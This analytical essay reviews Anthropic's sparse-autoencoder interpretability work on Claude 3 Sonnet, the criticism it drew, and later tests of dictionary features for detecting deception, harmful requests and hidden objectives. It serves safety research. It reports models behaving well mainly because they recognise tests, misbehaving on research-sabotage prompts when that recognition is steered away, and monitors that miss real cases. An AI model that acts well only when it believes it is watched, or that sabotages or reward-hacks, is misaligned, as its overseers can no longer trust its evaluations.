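The clamping result doesn't establish that the feature detects deception. If the feature represented lying, turning it up should have produced more lies. It may instead represent dilemmas, and turning it up may simply have made Sonnet talk about the one it faced, since the user wanted it to forget a word and it couldn't. Sonnet would then have told the truth only as a side effect, and the same clamp might not change a false reply that involves no dilemma.

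It's also debatable whether the original reply was deceptive. People often say "forget it" to mean "don't bring it up again", and a model that answers "done" may be following that convention. The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet internally represented its reply as false.

A single prompt also can't establish a detector's error rate. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a feature fires on 90% of deceptive replies and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 1,998 honest ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. A feature for dilemmas could easily fire on more than 2% of honest replies, since people often ask chatbots for advice about difficult choices. To measure the error rate, the team would have needed to test the feature on many false replies and a set of similar true ones. It would also have needed to clamp unrelated features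 to check whether they too made the model tell the truth.

### The assistant and the tropes around it

Several features fire on a wide range of prompts in Anthropic's conversation format, even though the dictionaries' training data contained no such prompts. One of the most consistent, 1M/80091, fires in ordinary text on dialogue and the idea of an assistant, including interview transcripts and lines spoken by a host or secretary.

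The team suspected that this feature was important to how Sonnet represents the character it plays. When a user asks "Who are you?", Sonnet normally answers that it is an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature clamped at minus two times its maximum, it answered that it was a person who was there to help. This result gives the idea some support, but it comes from one question, and the steered answer still sounds like an assistant's. The clamping could also have made the words "artificial intelligence" less likely without affecting Sonnet's broader representation of its character.

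In another experiment, the team asked Sonnet four questions: what it is like to be Sonnet, what is going on in its head, how it is doing and how it feels. They collected the features that fired most strongly across the four and removed any that also fired on a question about the weather. The labels of the 12 that remained include:

- saying "I'm fine" when this isn't sincere
- ghosts, souls and angels
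- androids and other artificial beings
- an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- being trapped or confined
- statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional

The other five features respond to gendered pronouns applied to robots, words such as "I" and "me", reported speech, negation and service jobs. Templeton and colleagues concluded that Sonnet's representation of its assistant character draws on common stories about AI and is "heavily anthropomorphized".

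Scaling Monosemanticity warns against reading too much into the list of features. An active feature for dangerous AI doesn't mean that the model has malicious goals, and active features for self-awareness don't mean that it is conscious. The team doesn't know how Sonnet uses these features, and some possible uses are ordinary. Sonnet might need a feature for emotions to say that it has no emotions, or one for harmful AI to explain that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

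The warning seems right, and the test's design gives another reason for it. Questions about an AI's feelings will activate features for AI and feelings in almost any model trained on science fiction, and the weather question would not have removed those features. The list therefore shows what Sonnet associates with the subject of the questions. Questions about the feelings of a named human or a fictional robot would have been a better comparison, since they could have shown which of the 12 features are specific to Sonnet itself.

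### Whether the features would work on new kinds of input

Templeton and colleagues describe a hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use. For this to work, a feature must still fire when its concept turns up in a form that the autoencoder never saw. They had two reasons for optimism:

- **From text to images.** The team trained the dictionaries only on text, but many features also fire on relevant pictures.
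- **From abstract to concrete.** The unsafe code feature fires on general discussion of security flaws and on actual flaws in code. If other features behave similarly, a dictionary trained on *discussions* of AI deception might also catch a real case.

Both observations show only that features can fire on new kinds of input. A safety test needs features that rarely fail to fire when they should, and Anthropic found many such failures, even on ordinary text, in sensitivity tests two months later. The team also chose the images by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons.

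Scaling Monosemanticity also reports that features for Python syntax carried over only partly to similar programming languages such as Java, and not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The code error feature was the only one the team had found that clearly worked across many programming languages.

A feature that responds to descriptions of deception is also less likely to respond to the model's own lies than a feature for descriptions of security flaws is to respond to flawed code. A security flaw and a description of it often appear on the same web page, so it is useful for a language model to represent them similarly. But the model's training text contains many stories about people and robots who lie, and hardly any labelled examples of its own lies. A model could represent "someone in this text is lying" and "what I am writing is false" along different directions, and a dictionary trained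 on stories might contain only the first.

### What Anthropic claimed

Templeton and colleagues write that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They also say that the features' existence is unsurprising, because Sonnet was trained on many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They are more interested in when the features fire, for example during a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) or when someone asks for help with weapons.

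Scaling Monosemanticity describes two ways in which its results could mislead. The autoencoder might group fine-grained concepts in a way that creates false patterns, or a feature's effects might not match the texts that activate it. Anthropic had seen no evidence of either problem at the time, but within five months it had clear evidence of the second, when turning up the gender bias awareness feature also raised age bias.

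Anthropic's announcement on the same day was more confident. It called the work "a significant advance" and the first detailed look inside a modern language model in commercial use. Many of the safety claims are hedged, such as that it "might be possible" to monitor models for deception or remove dangerous subjects entirely. Near the end, Anthropic says that it still has to show that the features can improve safety. But two statements go further than the paper:

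- Anthropic wrote that, because steering works, the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. In the paper's later abstract, the team lists the lack of a rigorous test of faithfulness among its main limitations.
- Anthropic wrote that the techniques "can provide" a test set for safety, which the paper describes only as a hope.

The announcement's description of the scam email demonstration is also a little stronger than the paper's example supports. In the announcement, Sonnet refuses to write a scam email until the feature overrides its safety training. In the paper, the user asks for "an email asking someone to send money to me", which could be an innocent request. Sonnet's normal refusal was arguably too cautious, so the example is weaker evidence that the feature can override a justified refusal. Anthropic pointed out that users can't steer the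 model this way, and that anyone with access to a model's weights has much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for businesses, has the boldest wording. It acknowledges that the research is at an early stage and that people can work out what models are "thinking" only to a limited degree. It lists future benefits for companies, including more precise control and warnings about deceptive models. Under "Regulatory Readiness", it says that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model arrived at an output. The Sonnet work did not provide anything close to an audit trail. The team had ranked the features in one layer that contributed to a few answers, and even circuit tracing, a year later, gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts.

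Outside reactions were mostly enthusiastic. The software developer Simon Willison called the work "big advances" and singled out the sycophancy features as a delight. A United Nations University blog post called it a significant step towards systems that follow ethical standards and safety protocols. In a New York Times article published on the day of release, Chris Olah, who provided research guidance for the project, said that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

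### Casper's criticism

The sharpest criticism appeared the same day. Stephen Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, a post in his series on making interpretability useful to engineers, wrote that the paper was full of brilliant experiments but had fallen short of his expectations. He could be precise about this because he had published ten predictions on 5 May, more than two weeks earlier. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces them in full. In shortened form, they were:

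| Prediction | Probability | Happened, according to Casper |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the texts that activate a feature make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Steering with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finetuning through the features that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Evidence that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
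| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the dictionary's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Doing the same for a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Using reconstruction error to detect unusual cases, such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training with disturbances to the features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

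For several of these, Casper also wanted evidence that the method was competitive with existing alternatives. He counted the team's safety experiments towards the third prediction but not the sixth, because they did not show that using features was a competitive way to remove a harmful behaviour.

He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was his probability that it would. The three successes add 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures subtract 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the 3 actual successes minus the 3.74 he expected.

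The score is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the predictions were independent, Casper's probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the most likely single outcome was the actual one, in which only the first three happened. He was therefore a good forecaster, and the paper was at most mildly disappointing by his own standard.

Casper's stronger point is that nearly all of the seven missing items would have tested whether dictionaries are useful for a practical task, and most would have required a comparison with other methods. He thought Anthropic had instead offered illustrative examples and "streetlight" demonstrations, in which researchers look where success is easiest to find. He contrasted this with the work of Marks and colleagues, who in 2024 used features to remove an unintended signal from a classifier, a task they had not picked to suit the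 method.

He also thought that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" suggest more than the evidence supports, while leaving Anthropic room to say it meant something more modest. He complained that the paper didn't cite earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to have a clear meaning only because of the texts that researchers happened to examine. He also objected that Anthropic doesn't submit this work to peer review, which might have caught such problems, and that its staff promote each new result widely.

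This led to his most serious charge. He was beginning to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work. By "safety washing" he meant using research to gain credit for safety with the media and governments. He said the publicity had real consequences, and pointed to a policy memo that seemed to treat interpretability as solved.

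### Replies and other assessments

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, wrote in the memo that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The memo can't have been a reaction to the Sonnet paper, since Casper was already citing it on the day the paper appeared. In the discussion below Casper's post, Cody Rushing called it unfair to blame Anthropic, whose researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Neel Nanda, who had replicated the 2023 results, accused a16z of lying to governments. Another commenter noted that John Carmack, who had signed a letter to President Biden containing the same passage, later admitted that the claim was false.

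Casper accepted that these points were basically fair. But he thought it was worth asking where the misconception came from, and he expected that Anthropic's general claims had contributed to it.

Chris Leong defended the paper's priorities. He argued that nobody had known whether the method would work on a large model, and that independent researchers could run many of the experiments Casper wanted but not the scaling experiment. This seems the best defence of what Anthropic chose to do first, but it gets weaker with time. Leong said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing robustness within a year.

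Zack Davis asked whether steering didn't already count as a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would mean choosing the changes in advance, then trying to make them with features, finetuning and other editing methods. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward, because training a dictionary takes a lot of compute before any change can be made. The following year, dictionary features did worse than simpler methods on AxBench, which supports his demand for baselines.

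Ryan Greenblatt shared some of Casper's concerns but agreed that the work was useful. He thought that people on social media systematically overrated it, which is a bad sign in a field meant to detect subtle and dangerous failures. He also questioned the plan to check that none of a model's features points to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide other goals. He thought this would need more precise results and technology that is much harder to develop to yield more than "a bit or two of evidence". Each bit of reassuring evidence halves the odds that a model is deceptive, so two bits would lower an initial estimate of 20% to about 6%, which is still too high to trust a powerful system.

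Aaron Scher asked whether clamping the sycophancy features would change a model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. He also looked through examples for the feature on AI that threatens humanity (34M/10247019) and found some that clearly fit the subject but activated the feature only weakly. If that is common, a monitoring system would miss real cases with a threshold above zero and raise many false alarms with a threshold of zero. Scher said that he had picked his example by hand and had not read the paper closely, but the misses that Anthropic soon found support his concern.

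In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi (2024) raised a related concern about naming features after the examples that activate them most. He also praised Anthropic for making the method work on a production model and especially liked the code error feature.

None of this settles the charge of safety washing, which is about motives. The paper's caveats weaken the charge, since a team that only wanted credit would probably not write that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. The information sheet for businesses slightly supports the charge. Casper's practical complaint doesn't depend on motives, and he was right in May 2024 that Anthropic had not yet shown its features to be better than existing tools at any safety task.

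## Whether dictionaries later helped to detect or audit harmful behaviour

Templeton and colleagues gave two arguments for preferring dictionaries to linear probes. A dictionary has to be trained only once, however many concepts researchers later look up, and it might reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. Later studies have mostly provided evidence against the first argument and some evidence for the second.

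A linear probe scores an activation vector x as w · x + c, where w and c are fitted to labelled examples. Researchers can train the same kind of classifier on feature activations instead of x. Most of the comparisons below use AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

### Prompts about biological weapons

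In October 2024, Anthropic reported its own attempt in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues). The researchers trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. For Sonnet, they trained a new dictionary with a million features on text with extra biology. They recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations.

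On Sonnet, the features did best on prompts written by a language model, while the raw activations did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human". The features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, a way of writing data in plain characters. On those prompts, the features scored 0.96 and misordered 4% of pairs, compared with 0.90 and 10% for the raw activations.

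The team asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and wrote that raw activations may be preferable when accuracy matters most. It counted against the dictionary that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild, did about as well as one trained on the features. The team suspected that the cause was shrinkage, which leaves a little of every feature in the error, but did not investigate.

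The features also worked well only when the dictionary's training text and the classifier's prompts used the same conversation format as the model's own training. Adding biology text to the dictionary's training text improved the results on every dataset except the "human" one. If each new subject needs a dictionary trained with that subject in mind, researchers would have to repeat the training for each one.

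### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods applied to raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

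With so many methods, some feature classifier will beat the others on some tasks by luck. The team therefore tested whether adding feature classifiers to a practitioner's existing tools would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without feature classifiers as an option.

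Features also gave no meaningful average improvement when there were as few as two training examples, when one class made up only 5% of the data, or when up to half the labels were wrong. The small-sample result weakens Anthropic's argument the most, because a ready-made list of concepts should help most when labelled examples are scarce.

Features did not generalise better to unfamiliar data either. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had fired in every language Anthropic tried, but Anthropic had chosen that feature for close study.

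Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for Anthropic's better result. Anthropic had used a single set of bioweapons prompts, which might be one of the few on which features win. Its baseline was also weak. Taking the highest value of each raw coordinate makes little sense if individual coordinates have no meaning, as there is good reason to believe. A better baseline is a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The effect on the share of datasets that features won was large:

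| Classifier on features | Classifier on raw activations | Features win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two above | Last token or learned weights | 8.7% |

Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly found promising results for dictionaries that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that these results "initially tricked" them. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reported that features beat the alternatives on safety-related datasets, but according to Kantamneni and colleagues, it compared them only with probes on a single token.

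The old design of Sonnet's dictionaries probably does not explain any failure to detect harmful behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka, and found that newer types did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test closer to the monitoring an AI company might want. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the classifiers on requests from other datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks not seen in training. The test data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

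The ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the new data. No single feature could separate even the training examples well, and a classifier with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had expected features to do well here, because an ordinary probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to.

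One possible reason was that the dictionary, much like Sonnet's, had been trained on ordinary documents rather than real chats. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but wrote that it alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also pointed to failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge, and to known faults such as absorption and poor sensitivity. Above all, they thought that if dictionaries were a big step forward, tasks on which they beat simpler methods should be easier to find. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for now. It kept them as a tool and did not think everyone else should stop working on them, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

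Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this study and the one with 113 datasets, so the two are not fully independent, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found ordinary probes better than features at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested lie detection on one layer of Gemma 2 27B and found that features were generally equal to raw activations or slightly worse. Features improved some classifiers in a "harm-pressure" setting, where signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals.

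### Why a probe can beat features from the same activations

Part of the reason is what the reconstruction leaves out. An activation x is the reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, so a probe's score (apart from the constant c) is

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

Since x̂ is a weighted sum of feature directions, w · x̂ is a linear classifier on the features, with weight w · dᵢ on feature i. The ordinary probe can also use w · e, which carries information the features lack if the concept lies partly in the error.

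Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training a probe on the reconstructions. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on data like the training set, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Its AUC on the new data was therefore about 0.95, so it would rank a negative example above a positive one in roughly 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary probe.

An autoencoder is also trained without the labels, to reconstruct the model's activations on all kinds of text, so nothing in its training favours a single feature for "harmful request". It may instead have narrow features for poisons, hacking and fraud. The few that best separate the training examples may then fail to activate on a new kind of harmful request. An ordinary probe can use whichever direction best separates the classes, even if that direction isn't in the dictionary. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether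 their dictionary had missed a concept that Gemma uses or whether Gemma has no simple concept of harmful intent.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments provide little evidence about dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might lose, because the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the AUC had fallen on the unfamiliar data.

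A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap counts against dictionaries whatever its cause. This is hard to dispute as a judgement about practical use. The main studies also used labelled examples to choose the features, so researchers still had to do the labelling. Marks's point matters more for the scientific question, because a dictionary could describe a model well and still be a poor basis for a classifier.

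### Finding what nobody was looking for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries lose to other methods on tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as detection and steering, but do better when the researcher is trying to find the concept.

The main example is a 2025 study, led by Movva, of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, kept the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. This produced a greater number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model alone, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar analysis of the human judgements used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

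Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature suggests a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly, check whether the pattern is real and then ignore the feature. This is a good answer to worries about low sensitivity, but it deals only with false leads. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, researchers get no prompt to check for it, and the missing concepts could be the most important ones for safety. Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction after the results were known, and the same five researchers ran the headline study, so the distinction still needs testing on new tasks.

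In Anthropic's bioweapons study, a dictionary feature helped expose a weakness in the classifiers. The feature pushed one classifier towards "harmless" and fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as word limits and italics, which mostly accompanied harmless prompts in the synthetic data. The team took three endings containing such instructions and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature-based classifier and the one that used raw activations rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings suggested by the most important raw coordinates, mostly polite thanks, worked far less well.

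DeepMind's researchers found a similar flaw when a feature for question marks led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the methods. The correction probably helped the ordinary probe too, so their results may understate what the dictionary contributed.

Even here, simpler methods can find much of what dictionaries find. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature for punctuation to discover that, in a dataset for telling AI writing from human writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature and an ordinary probe both flagged ungrammatical sentences that had been marked as correct, but the feature was considerably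 more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### The auditing game

A blind test gives stronger evidence of discovery, because the organisers know the answer and the investigators don't. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and his co-authors trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Marks later listed this test among the tasks on which dictionary-based methods had at first seemed the best available. But semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, proved to be a good baseline.

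Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised, and that looking inside the model beats other methods on fewer tasks than they had thought. However, auditors can search the training data only if they have access to it, and the search may reveal little if no text in the data describes the objective.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might report what it thinks is correct or what it thinks the user believes is correct, and in most data the two answers are the same. A dictionary could help if it had separate features for the two behaviours. So far there is little evidence for this use. Marks's group had removed the influence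 of gender from a classifier of biographies without any examples labelled by gender, but deleting the gendered words was later found to work well too. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used a dictionary in its September 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The company believed this was the first time anyone had examined the internals of a leading language model in this way before release. Anthropic investigated what had changed inside the model during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

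To answer the first question, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one version of the model saved during post-training, and checked that it worked about as well on other versions. They then ran the same tests on an early version and the final one, and ranked the features by how much their activation increased. On tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, the top ten included features for "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and, on some tests, "Rationalism and AI safety". The final model apparently represented the tests as artificial more strongly than the early one.

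The same lists contained features for word fragments, JavaScript and the colons in data files, so the researchers still had to decide which changes mattered. The finding was only partly surprising, because statements that the model was being tested had become more common in its outputs. The dictionary added evidence that the model had also changed internally, and it gave the team feature directions to use in experiments.

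They steered against ten features and four vectors built from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They tested one direction at a time:

| Test | Normally says it is a test | Normally misbehaves | Misbehaves when steered | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
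| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Steering with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour on the synthetic temptations. This control is much better than any in the 2024 safety experiments, and it makes it unlikely that just any large enough disturbance would have had the same effect. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but that this explained only some of its improvement over earlier models. The company couldn't fully rule out that the directions also represented something about ethics, in which case steering against them would have weakened more than the model's awareness of being tested.

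The evidence from natural behaviour was weaker. The team collected 1,000 responses from an early version of the model and checked whether four of the features could predict which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, the features did only slightly better than chance, so they would be a poor way to detect misalignment.

No features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that had changed. Anthropic warned that this doesn't rule out deception. The warning is justified, because earlier dictionaries lacked features for some concepts and had others that didn't always activate when they should have.

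The audit also used methods that need no dictionary. One of them compares a new model with an older one by exaggerating their differences. For every possible next token, it computes

new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

Exaggerating the differences in logits between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model say more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. With α = 1, a token whose logit rose by 2 between the models gains another 2. The vectors from pairs of prompts also did well, although in 2024 vectors built from one or two examples had mostly failed to steer Sonnet usefully. In a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic singled out the vector for fictional scenarios and the feature for fake content for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. Once researchers know that awareness of tests is the issue, they may not need the dictionary to study it.

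### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, Anthropic was also using features to monitor a model during training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company identified features for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system then regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, adds that the dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and that Anthropic used gradient attribution, as it had with Sonnet in 2024, to find the features that influenced the output. These features have labels such as "avoiding suspicion", "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

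Dictionaries are better suited to picking out transcripts for review than to serving as a fixed alarm. If a feature flags an odd transcript, a person or another model can read it and decide what happened, so a false alarm only wastes time. Missed cases are more serious, because a transcript on which no relevant feature fires may never be reviewed. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that one dictionary can serve several versions of a model during training, but Anthropic has had to repeat the "one-time" work of training a dictionary for later models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

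## What Anthropic withheld and what others could repeat

Anthropic never released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so outsiders could not record its activations, train a dictionary on them or clamp a feature. Customers received only the text that Sonnet generated. To check the results, outsiders can study what Anthropic published or try the same method on a model whose weights are public.

### What the paper leaves out

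Templeton and colleagues say that because Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons," they don't report the model's size, leave the units off certain plots, and use a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The simplified tokenizer probably affects how the examples look, since the highlighted pieces of text may not be the exact tokens Sonnet read.

They also leave out several details without comment:

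- the number of the layer they studied, which they describe only as the middle one
- how many activations they used to train each dictionary
- how much compute the training took
- the weights of the dictionaries

Some of what Anthropic withheld would reveal the model's size. Each feature direction is a list of D numbers, where D is the width of the residual stream, so publishing even one would reveal D. The middle layer's number would reveal roughly how many layers Sonnet has. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × D² weights, so if the middle layer were number 40, for a total of about 80 layers, and D were 8,192, Sonnet would have about 64 billion weights. Templeton and colleagues don't give this as their reason, but they could hardly have released the dictionaries and kept the size secret.

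Without the training figures, it's hard to tell how much compute a repetition would take. Training takes about six operations per weight for each activation. If D were 4,096 and the 34M dictionary were trained on 800 million activations, the largest number Anthropic had called typical a month earlier, training would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 900 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. With D twice as large and ten times as many activations, it would take 18,000 chip-hours. Neither figure includes the compute for running the language model to produce the activations.

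The text examples on the feature pages come from two standard research datasets, The Pile (without its Books3 section) and Common Crawl. This let Anthropic show what a feature fires on without showing its internal training data. But the examples include no conversations in the format used for finetuning, and many read like Hacker News comments or film subtitles, which The Pile contains. This may be why the examples for "brain sciences" look like a forum thread about what to read.

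Templeton and colleagues chose not to link to the examples for one feature because the texts are unpleasant. That general harm feature favours "cannot" when a user asks how to make methamphetamine. Their appendix lists a feature with a similar description, 1M/954062, which may be the same one, but they don't say so.

### What an outsider could check

Anthropic published the full loss function, the main training settings, pages of examples for individual features, an interactive map of neighbouring features and transcripts of replies from the steered model.

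The feature pages are more useful than a list of top examples because they let readers check whether a label still fits when the feature fires weakly. Templeton and colleagues divided the range between zero and each feature's maximum into equal bands and sampled texts at random from each band. However, the feature fires on every sampled text, so the pages help readers judge specificity but give them almost no evidence about sensitivity.

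The table lists the paper's six key results and how far the published material allows a reader to check them:

| Result | What a reader can check | What a proper test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders find interpretable features in large models | Whether labels fit the published texts | Feature activations on new texts |
| Scaling laws can guide training | Whether the method makes sense | The loss, size and compute of each run |
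| Features respond across languages and to images | Whether the chosen examples fit | Activations on new sentences and pictures |
| Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries | Whether the published curves support the rule | The model, all three dictionaries and word counts for the training text |
| Steering changes behaviour as the label predicts | Whether the published replies fit | The ability to clamp any feature and count failures |
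| Some features relate to safety | Whether labels and chosen replies fit | Activations on harmful and harmless replies that the team didn't select |

To repeat most of these results, an outsider would need to see which features activate on a new text or clamp a feature they chose. The public came closest to this with Golden Gate Claude, where users could choose the prompts but not the feature.

The public record of that demo now consists largely of posts and screenshots. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking for pet pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. The blog AI Weirdness has a screenshot of a user asking for a pancake recipe with no mention of bridges, and the model begins by recommending the views from the Golden Gate Bridge. People tend to share the funniest replies, so we can't tell from the posts how often the clamp failed.

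Repeating the project at full size would also take a lot of engineering. The project drew on an interpretability team of 18 people, who split the autoencoder across several chips, built a system to shuffle a very large set of activations, and adapted their displays to handle millions of features. Templeton and colleagues credit individuals with these tasks but describe each in only a sentence or so.

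### The retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic announced on 21 January 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Sonnet and did so on 21 July, 14 months after the paper, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail. The date applied to Anthropic's own platforms, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules.

Customers had never had access to Sonnet's activations, so the model's retirement made little difference to whether they could check the dictionaries. But researchers can no longer use Anthropic's platforms to run the simplest checks, which needed only the text Sonnet produced. Before the retirement, anyone could ask Sonnet to forget a word, name the capital of Kobe Bryant's state or list the London boroughs, and compare its normal behaviour with the paper's account.

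The same page lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It explained that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. The wording of the promise covers Claude 3 Sonnet, though it doesn't name the model.

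So Anthropic could probably still run the tests that later research suggests, such as measuring the sensitivity of Sonnet's features. Outsiders gain nothing from preserved weights unless Anthropic gives them access. The promise also doesn't mention the dictionaries. Without them, even Anthropic would have to train new ones, which would probably contain a different set of features. The blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment also ends if the company does, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

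Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, which had scored the labels of Sonnet's features, on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely but made an exception for Opus because it was popular, and that it made no similar commitment for future models. Opus may therefore be easier to access today than Sonnet.

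### Copies on open models

In 2024, the developer Paul Pauls repeated the procedure on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. He describes the project, *Llama 3.2 Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoders*, as a side project that took a lot of his time and money. He covered every step from recording activations to labelling features, and published his code, data and trained models.

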